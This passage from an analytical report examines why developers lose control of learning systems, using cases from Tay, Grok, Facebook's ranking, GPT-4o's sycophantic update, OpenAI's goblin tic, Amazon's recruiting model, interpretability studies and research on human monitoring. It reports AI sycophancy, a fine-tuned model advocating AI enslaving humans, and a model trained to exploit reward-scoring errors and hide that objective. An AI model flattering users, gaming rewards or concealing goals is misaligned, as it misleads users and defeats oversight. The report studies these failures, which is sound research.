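The common claim that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned bigotry from its users is only partly established. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, reported that anyone could make Tay post a message by writing "repeat after me" before it. A program that echoes a message has not learned anything from it. Microsoft had advertised Tay as learning from conversation, so some of its other messages may well have come from learning, but nobody outside the company can say how many.

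### Grok and the difference an instruction makes

Developers who saved the version they released can separate the two explanations by giving that version the same input. If it misbehaves in the same way, the fault was present at launch. Otherwise, the system has changed since. A saved copy of Tay would presumably have repeated whatever people told it to repeat, so testers could have found that fault before launch.

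In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and made a series of antisemitic remarks. According to MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. To a reader, the remarks looked much like Tay's.

But xAI had placed the instruction in the system prompt, the text a chatbot receives before each user's message. A system prompt changes the model's input but not its weights, so if the instruction was the whole cause, deleting it would restore the earlier behaviour at once. A mistaken instruction therefore needs a different repair from a bad feedback loop, though it can do as much harm.

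Musk thought the instruction was only part of the cause. He said he had tried and failed to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, and complained that the problems lay in the underlying model. He also called Grok "too eager to please and be manipulated". If he was right, the instruction brought out a tendency that training had already produced. But nothing in this account suggests that Grok's weights changed while it was posting.

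MIRI, a research institute that campaigns to halt the race to build more powerful AI, concludes from such cases that engineers cannot fix the root problem and can only patch symptoms by trial and error. The Grok episode supports only the narrower claim that one sentence in a prompt had effects xAI did not foresee, and that further edits to the prompt did not fix them. It does not establish whether retraining would have worked.

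### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Tay's loop ran for less than a day. Facebook's ran for years, and its developers studied it in detail as it went.

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the new ranking would favour posts from friends and family and posts that started conversations, and show less from publishers and businesses. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find the time more valuable.

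In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to describe a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using the site. Facebook's teams never worked out exactly what caused the decline.

The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave a post points for the responses it drew. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Without the multipliers, a holiday photograph with 200 likes and 2 significant comments would earn 260 points. An insulting post with 20 likes, 30 angry reactions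 and 20 significant comments would earn 770, even if most of the comments were complaints.

Facebook's staff chose the points, but the system changed its own predictions. To rank a post, the software has to estimate how likely each user is to respond to it. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) explains that the company continuously updates its prediction models from people's interactions with their friends.

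Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook executive that the ranking rewarded divisive posts, and that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the change, so he had a reason to criticise it.

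Facebook's researchers found other evidence for his complaint. They reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the ranking favoured. In April 2019 two of them wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks drew the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their own negativity. Still, the parties' change in behaviour is the fifth step of the loop, and Facebook could not retrain the parties.

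The company also misread some user feedback. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the angry reaction on posts they disliked, according to the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The ranking system counted that reaction as five likes, so users who followed his advice to try to correct the system caused it to show more such posts.

One of Facebook's main means of correction turned out to be weak too. When its software judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score to push it down the feed. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Half a billion is still enough for the top of the feed. It would take 21 halvings to bring such a post down to an ordinary score. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working", one employee wrote.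 (Demotions failed again during a ranking fault in 2021–22, which had a different cause.)

The table below lists the main corrections that employees proposed or Facebook made. It combines the two newspapers' accounts with Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note.

| Date | Correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Count an emoji reaction as four likes instead of five | Adopted |
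| April 2019 | Demote posts that draw a disproportionate number of angry reactions | Adopted, with unclear use and effects |
| April 2019 | Limit reshares that reach people with no link to the original poster | Facebook later demoted long chains of reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia |
| Second half of 2019 | Count "angry", "wow" and "haha" as one like or as nothing | Facebook dropped the worldwide version at the last minute |
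| Spring 2020 | Stop boosting civic and health posts for the responses they may draw further down a chain of reshares | Adopted |
| April 2020 | Extend that change to other posts | Zuckerberg would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI |
| 2020 | Count every reaction as 1.5 likes | Adopted |
| September 2020 | Count "angry" as nothing, and "love" and "sad" as two likes | Adopted |
| August 2021 | Give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts | Facebook gradually expanded its tests |

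The company gave up less by limiting a correction to civic and health posts, but the correction then depended on another learned system to recognise those posts. According to the internal note, this classifier had poor coverage in many of the countries Facebook considered at risk of violence, so the team proposed removing the boost from all posts in most of those countries for a one-month trial.

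The clearest result came after Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. An employee had suspected from the beginning that favouring controversial posts might invite abuse. Facebook took about three years to act on that suspicion, and the loss of engagement that might have justified waiting did not occur. This doesn't settle the dispute about reshares, where the loss of engagement could have been real.

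Facebook rejected the newspapers' interpretation. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said some had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with this. *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, by Clegg (2021), the company's vice president of global affairs, was the fullest reply. He called it "just plain false" that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so a company may consider a researcher's idea and still reject it.

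A report by the tracking company NewsWhip found that divisive subjects and angry reactions were prominent on Facebook about 14 months after the change, but Nieman Lab, discussing the report, added that such material might have risen even without the ranking. The political scientists Petersen and Bor (2021) disputed the claim that Facebook makes people angrier, and put more of the blame on people who are hostile anyway. They may be right, but a ranking that shows everyone more of those people's posts is still a problem, even if it doesn't make anyone more hostile.

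Clegg's distinction is useful because two different things went wrong. Facebook lost control in the narrow sense when its demotions did not work and publishers responded to the points in ways that defeated their purpose. Zuckerberg, however, could have corrected a problem by removing a boost, but chose not to do so everywhere because interactions might fall. That was a decision about which goal came first. The company, now called Meta, has since made other decisions of this kind. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that in January 2025 Meta told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation.

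### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot can also learn from its users when its developers use feedback to train a new release. In 2025, the weights of OpenAI's ChatGPT did not change during a conversation, but OpenAI could train the next version on people's ratings.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, among other things. For an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes to improve the use of memory and fresher data. It had tested many such adjustments separately before combining them.

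The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company's early assessment was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably increased the sycophancy.

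An example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each of three adjustments adds 15 percentage points to the ratings' share of the total reward.

| Share from users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
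| 15% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 45% | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Training still favours the honest answer after any one or two of the three adjustments, but with all three it begins to favour flattery. Someone who tested the adjustments one at a time would have approved each of them.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The model generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the behaviour of a small number of users trying the new model with that of other users, and those trying it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and launched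 the update.

The A/B test was hardly an independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good ratings from users, and the test measured whether users liked it. An update that had become too agreeable would probably pass. The only evidence that did not come from a score was the testers' unease, and OpenAI later called its decision to override their concerns "the wrong call".

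OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported the rollback as a response to complaints about the model's tone. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one answer, but it is weak evidence of whether a month of such answers helped that user.

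OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality can now block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates. These changes address what went wrong in April, but they depend on someone being willing to hold back a popular model because testers think something is wrong with it.

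### What a quick rollback proves

The GPT-4o episode can be read as a success. OpenAI monitored the release, recognised the problem within three days, had a good earlier version to restore and published a frank account of its mistakes. The company fairly argues that evaluations will never catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. Its oversight worked very well compared with that of Facebook, which took years to fix a single weight.

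A rollback restores the model but does nothing about the conversations that have already taken place. Wiener's argument about timing applies here, because OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and about two more to remove the update completely. That is quick enough if the harm is embarrassing flattery, but much too slow for somebody whom the model encouraged to do something rash on the Friday evening. OpenAI did not report how many people this affected, but it acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

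Another reason the rollback was quick is that the flattery was obvious enough for users to notice and complain. If the update had been a third as sycophantic, it would have passed the same evaluations and far fewer people would have objected. The rollback is therefore good evidence that OpenAI could withdraw a bad version after recognising it, but rather weak evidence that it would recognise the next one.

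Rollback works best when a fault is confined to one version and people outside the company have not adapted to it. At Facebook, publishers and political parties had already changed what they posted, and restoring the old ranking would not have reversed that. OpenAI had a different problem a few months after the GPT-4o update, when a trait began to appear in successive models.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a verbal habit spread. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the search. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase did not seem especially alarming, and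 the habit may have started earlier.

The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as the average response without it. OpenAI compared outputs from training and found that, in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned a goblin or gremlin. Nobody had intended to reward these words, which happened to be common in the playful style the company wanted.

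The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop in which the model takes the place of the users:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often.
4. Developers use some of the model's answers as examples for further training.
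5. The model learns from these examples to produce the tic more readily still.

A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The account is persuasive about where the habit began but less conclusive about how much the reused answers contributed, because the habit could also have spread from one personality to the rest within a single round of training. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the reused answers, and it reports no such comparison.

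In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 fell. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees testing it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed at once, and the company added an instruction telling the model not to mention them.

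The mentions of goblins did little harm, and they were unusually easy to trace because anyone can count a word. A tendency to agree too readily, or to claim that unfinished work is complete, could enter the training examples in the same way, but there would be no particular word to search for.

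## How complexity takes away the ability to steer

OpenAI withdrew the personality in which mentions of goblins had multiplied, yet its next model mentioned them more often. Developers tend to blame this kind of problem on complexity, which can mean at least three things: a system has many parts, its parts affect one another, or it has changed so many times that nobody remembers why it is the way it is. These conditions often occur together, but they make a system hard to steer for different reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

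### Many parts, and many more pairs

Boeing says a 747 has about six million parts, half of them fasteners. A mechanic can check one rivet without thinking about another at the far end of the wing, so checking twice as many rivets takes about twice as long. More parts therefore require more labour, which a company can usually pay for.

The work of testing grows much faster if any part may affect any other. A system of *n* parts has *n(n − 1)/2* pairs, which is 190 for 20 parts and 19,900 for 200. At a minute a pair, checking the smaller system would take a tester about three hours, and the larger one eight working weeks. Some faults involve three parts at once, and 200 parts make 1.3 million groups of three. Other faults involve even more parts. In one corner of Thompson's evolved circuit, holding any single cell fixed did no measurable harm, but holding all of them fixed did.

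Engineers who design a machine avoid having to check most pairs of parts by making sure that most pairs cannot interact. With a learned system, engineers usually cannot tell which pairs they can skip.

### Changing anything changes everything

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google call this difficulty the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes its inputs together, so if the values of one input change, the model may change the weight it gives to all the others, whether developers retrain it from scratch or let it adapt as it runs. Adding or removing an input, using different training data or changing a learning setting can have the same effect.

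A small case shows how this entanglement works. Suppose that a quantity *y* is exactly the sum of two inputs, *y = x₁ + x₂*. Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. A model fitted by least squares gives each input a weight of 1. The developers then remove *x₂*, perhaps because it is expensive to collect, and fit the model again. The best weight on *x₁* is now

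*Cov(x₁, y)/Var(x₁) = (1 + 0.8)/1 = 1.8*.

Nobody changed *x₁*, and it affects *y* exactly as before, but its weight has risen by 80 per cent because it now also stands in for the missing input.

The developers may not notice, since the smaller model still explains 90 per cent of the variation in *y*. But it now depends on the correlation between the two inputs. If they later become unrelated, the model will explain only 18 per cent of the variation, while a model refitted to the new conditions would explain 50 per cent. Sculley and colleagues warn that this brittleness arises because many learning methods cannot identify which of two correlated inputs is the cause.

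One proposed remedy for entanglement is to train several models separately and combine their answers. This works well when the models make different mistakes, but combining them creates a new entanglement. If two models have uncorrelated errors, each with a variance of 1, the average of their answers has an error variance of 0.5. Suppose a developer then reduces one model's error variance to 0.8, but its remaining errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the other model's. The error variance of the average rises to 0.72, so improving one model has made the combined answers worse.

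Entanglement can also spread from one system to another. If a signal always reads too low, a model that uses it learns to compensate, and continues to do so after another team corrects the signal. Sculley and colleagues describe a worse arrangement, in which developers train a small model to correct the output of an existing one, then another to correct that. This may eventually lead to what the paper calls an "improvement deadlock", where making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. The team that owns the original model may not know who uses its output, because other teams can read it from a log file without telling anyone.

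Training a language model to change one behaviour can also change others that seem unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they expected. It also said that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice in about 20 per cent of its answers to a set of questions unrelated to programming. The researchers chose questions likely to reveal the change, so the figure would be lower in ordinary use. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, which shows that the insecure code alone did not cause it. A developer who tested only the model's programming would have missed the change in its other answers.

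### Amazon's recruiting model

Amazon had a problem with correlated inputs that it could not solve to its own satisfaction. Reuters (Dastin, 2018) reported that an Amazon team had been working since 2014 on software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and places, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from the CVs of past applicants, most of whom were men. By 2015 the company had realised that the software's ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

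Amazon edited the software to treat those terms as neutral, but the models could still have found other ways of sorting applicants that discriminated against women. The models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

The two-input example suggests why removing a word helps so little. Let *x₂* be the trait that the developers want the score to ignore, and *x₁* an input correlated with it. With both inputs in the model, the score's correlation with *x₂* is 0.95. After the developers remove *x₂* and refit, it is still 0.80. They could remove *x₁* as well, but among 50,000 terms there will be others correlated with the trait, and combinations that reveal it even though each term is harmless on its own. Some of those terms will also help predict whether the applicant can do the job.

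The developers could instead have compared the scores of equally qualified men and women. That would have shown whether the bias remained, without anyone having to find each word that carried it. But they would have needed a reliable way to judge who was equally qualified, and the company had hoped the software would provide more or less that.

Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people and their results seemed almost random. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, although Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations. Amazon could stop the project at any time, but its developers failed to correct the software, because they could fix each bias they found but could not show that they had found them all. Reuters does not describe the software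 as learning from its own recommendations, so it was probably not a self-modifying system. If it had been, its developers would have faced the same problem again after every round of learning.

### Programs nobody understands any longer

Amazon's team at least knew how it had built its models. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, worried about programs whose makers had gone. He made this argument in the *Science* article *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), and most fully in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the article, he had in mind systems such as those the US military used to select targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers built them over many years by adding whatever made them work, without a theory of the whole. By the time such a system came into use, most of the original programmers had left,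 and no person or small group could understand it.

He concluded that people would be making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly. These rules would also become "immune to change", because any substantial modification by someone who did not understand the system would probably stop it working. By then, too many people would depend on the system for anyone to do away with it. In this report's terms, people would have lost the ability both to correct the system and to stop it, even though the off switch still worked.

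Small repairs can take away the ability to steer a system. In an essay on compulsive programmers, Weizenbaum (1975) described how a programmer fixes a fault so that the visible trouble goes away. Without a general theory of the system, the programmer can discover how its parts influence one another "only piecemeal and by experiment". Each fix adds another part that may influence the rest.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described the same process in a passage that Weizenbaum quoted and Rosenberg reproduced in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980). A programmer who keeps patching a program he only partly understands loses track of its details, and then begins to hope, rather than know, that it will do what he wants. Minsky expected that several programmers would soon work independently on the same program, each adding advice and testing it on different examples. The program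 would usually improve, but none of them would understand all of it. Rosenberg, whose thesis Weizenbaum supervised, added that it may be impossible for a manager, or even the team itself, to tell how well the team understands its system at a given moment.

On 1 August 2012, a system at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes. Sculley and colleagues cite the loss as a famous example of what forgotten code can do. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers. On that server, a setting meant for the new software started an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. While the old function was sending out large numbers of orders, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started the old function on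 those as well.

Knight's system did not learn, and its code was readable. The staff still made matters worse when they tried the standard remedy, a rollback, because they did not know what they were rolling back to. A self-modifying system is likely to accumulate leftover parts faster than a team of programmers can, and nobody will have had a reason for adding them.

### Perrow's normal accidents

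In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that events follow one another quickly, with little slack, so operators cannot pause the process to think. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) distinguish these accidents from ordinary component failures, where operators can at least understand what has broken.

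Complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. The people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise when a system is complex, but when it is tightly coupled they need to follow a central plan at once, because there is no time for anything else. Perrow thought that an organisation could not do both.

He also argued that safeguards can make accidents more likely, because they add parts and therefore interactions. In 1966 some of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted after a piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. The metal came from a plate that the builders had added late in the project as a safety measure. Adding five safeguards to a system of 20 parts raises the number of pairs to check, counted as above, from 190 to 300. Safeguards can also hide the condition of the machine, as the MH-96's duplicate channel did when it made up for failed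 parts without the pilot noticing. They can also mislead operators. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose reactor partly melted in 1979, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and left the operators more confused.

Some safeguards are still worthwhile because they remove more interactions than they add. Ray ran his evolving programs on a virtual computer that cut them off from everything outside, and Lenat put some code where EURISKO's heuristics could not reach it. These barriers differ from a monitor that reads signals from all over a system and intervenes when it finds a problem, because each signal gives the monitor another way to be wrong.

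Critics of Perrow pointed to organisations that run dangerous systems for decades without a major accident. These organisations put safety first, train constantly, often in simulators, and let people on the spot make decisions within a strong common culture. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two views by considering time. An inevitable accident may not matter if it would take much longer to happen than the system will be in use. But a good record makes people complacent, local practice moves away from written procedure, and the organisation may stop being reliable without its members noticing.

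That seems a fair answer for a reactor or an aircraft carrier, which changes little from year to year. It is less reassuring for systems that change themselves. A crew's training and simulators are based on the machine as it was when someone wrote the training, so the system can change until the procedures no longer fit it, even if the crew still follows them.

### Facebook's ranking fault of 2021–22

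Facebook had an interactive fault in a system with plenty of slack. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. According to an internal report obtained by The Verge (Heath, 2022), posts from repeat offenders were getting up to 30 per cent more views worldwide, when the ranking system should have pushed them down. The system was also failing to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. They traced it to a software bug introduced in 2019 that had no noticeable effect for about two years.

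The engineers saw the symptom quickly, so this was not mainly a failure of monitoring. They knew for five months that their demotions were not working but could not fix them, which is loss of control in the narrow sense. Restoring the previous month's version would not have helped, because it contained the bug too. An intermittent fault is also hard to test for, because if the trouble goes away after a change, the change may have fixed it or it may have been about to subside anyway.

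The internal report called the episode a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential risk. Meta's spokesman, Joe Osborne, confirmed that demotions had been inconsistent on five occasions but said that the increases were small and temporary and had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics. Both descriptions could be accurate, since exposure to a risk is not the same as harm. The cause was ordinary code, but the learned parts of the ranking system probably made it harder to find, because they can change a feed from one week to the next for many harmless reasons.

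### Why compilers and aircraft stay under control

A system can be too complex for any one person to understand and still be easy to change, provided that people can change one piece without understanding the rest. Weizenbaum listed some compilers (programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run) and operating systems among those that had already become too complex to change. He may have been right about particular ones in 1972, but he was wrong about compilers and operating systems in general, since people do maintain them. The developers of the Linux operating system's kernel release a new version every nine or ten weeks, usually with more than 10,000 changes, although none of them understands all of it.

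Linux's developers can do this partly because the program is modular. Its pieces affect each other mainly through interfaces, which are agreed ways of passing information, so a programmer who keeps to an interface can rewrite all the code behind it. Version control also records who changed each line, when, and usually why. Weizenbaum's programmers had no such record to consult when a program's history was forgotten.

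Compilers also have a specification. The standard for a programming language defines what a valid program means, so testers can tell a wrong translation from a right one. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, translated each with several compilers, and looked for disagreements, since these meant at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs. The main stages of one compiler, CompCert, had been mathematically proved to preserve a program's meaning, and six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong translations in those stages. Ordinary compilers contain many faults, but their developers can recognise a fault, repair it, and add a test to stop it coming back.

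Aircraft depend more on parts that stay the same. A replacement bolt has the strength listed in its data sheet, and fitting it does not change the strength of the other bolts. The manufacturer needs approval before changing a part that matters to safety. The X-15-3 was an exception because its control gains could change in flight without anyone's approval.

Sculley and colleagues point out that developers turn to machine learning exactly when they cannot express the behaviour they want in ordinary code, so they have no full specification to test a learned system against. Training spreads what the model learns across shared weights, without interfaces between parts. Each round of training may change any of those weights, so a part that passed its test last month may have changed since.

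Developers can recover some of their ability to steer. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen copy of any signal that other systems use until someone has checked the new version, and removing inputs one at a time to find those the model does not need. They also recommend labelling data sources so that software can trace what depends on them, and scoring a model separately on different slices of its data. Lenat did something similar when he split EURISKO's rules into small pieces of known kinds. These useful measures put boundaries around a model, but they do not reduce the entanglement inside it.

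### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity represents. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that to control a system, people must understand how it makes decisions and have an effective way to intervene. That is too strong as a general rule, since OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o without knowing which weights caused the flattery. But developers who want to remove one trait and keep everything else need to know where the trait is, or at least have some way to target it.

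Anthropic published one of the most detailed attempts in March 2025. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku in three steps:

1. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from features, which are patterns of activity that tend to correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas".
2. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features had influenced which others on the way to the answer.
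3. They suppressed or inserted features in the original model to check that the answer changed as the graph predicted.

Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. That is good evidence that the graph had identified a step the model really used. But the researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs left out part of what the model was doing.

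Another group at Anthropic tested whether such methods help people find a deliberately hidden fault. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the scoring of its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Access clearly mattered, but the experiment is weaker evidence for interpretability itself, because the successful teams could also search the training data and knew there was something to find.

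For systems that keep changing, the most relevant work is probably *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared a model's internal activity when it showed a trait, such as sycophancy, with its activity when it did not, and took the difference as a direction. They then trained the model on new data and measured how far it moved along that direction. This movement matched the change in behaviour well, so developers could use it to gauge parameter drift. Adjusting the model's activity along this direction after training reduced the trait but tended to make the model less capable, while adjusting it during training limited the trait with less loss of capability. The researchers tested only fairly small models and a few traits they had chosen beforehand.

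Other results have been discouraging. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that detectors built on the kind of features Anthropic uses were worse than a much simpler detector at spotting harmful requests in unfamiliar conditions, and it moved effort away from that research. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set 2027 as the company's target for interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model, which implies that interpretability could not yet do so. Williams and Yampolskiy warn, citing Three Mile Island, that an instrument that gives a wrong explanation can be worse than one that shows only that something has failed.

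Interpretability has therefore begun to provide a rough substitute for modularity by identifying features and directions that developers can name, measure and sometimes adjust separately. It does not provide a specification, because someone still has to decide which traits a model should have. It helps only partly with stability. Chen and colleagues showed that a direction found in one version can still be informative after further training, but a graph explains one answer from one version. If a model changed every day, its developers would have to redraw their graphs every day, or watch a few directions and accept that they would miss faults in others.

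## Why human supervisors miss the change

Measuring a model's internals helps developers only if someone looks at the measurements and recognises signs of trouble. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines, first radar operators and later pilots and chemical plant staff. They have found that even experienced people who are trying hard do this work badly, and that it gets harder as the machine becomes more reliable.

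### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) traced the difficulty to designers who regard human operators as unreliable. These designers leave the operator only the tasks they cannot think how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. A practised operator moves an industrial process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions. Someone who has spent months only watching tends to overshoot, and then cannot easily tell whether a fault in the plant or his own clumsiness caused the readings. He also needs more skill than usual, because something is already wrong when he takes over, and he needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel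 for the process. An operator responding to an alarm rarely has that long. The X-15's pilot had 17 seconds once the final oscillation began.

Citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Mackworth's volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small steps, and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16 per cent in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each later one. These results suggest that Bainbridge was too strong in calling this kind of monitoring "humanly impossible", but a supervisor who misses a quarter of the warning signs should not be the only safeguard.

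Her more basic objection was that if a computer considers more than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, even though the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trouble is beyond control.

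Bainbridge suggested that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that computers should make decisions by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also wanted operators to control the process by hand for part of each shift, or at least to practise on a simulator. Operators of the most successful systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice. Some of this advice is hard to apply to learning systems, since nobody can, for example, rank posts by hand for millions of people.

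### Complacency

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people supervise an imperfect automatic system while doing other work. Volunteers kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel in several tanks, and watched engine gauges. An automatic system handled most of the gauge faults, and the volunteers had to catch those it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

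Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of the faults the system missed, while those whose system's reliability kept switching caught about 82 per cent. In a second experiment, volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults. So the volunteers in the first experiment could see the faults, but their attention was on the joystick and the fuel.

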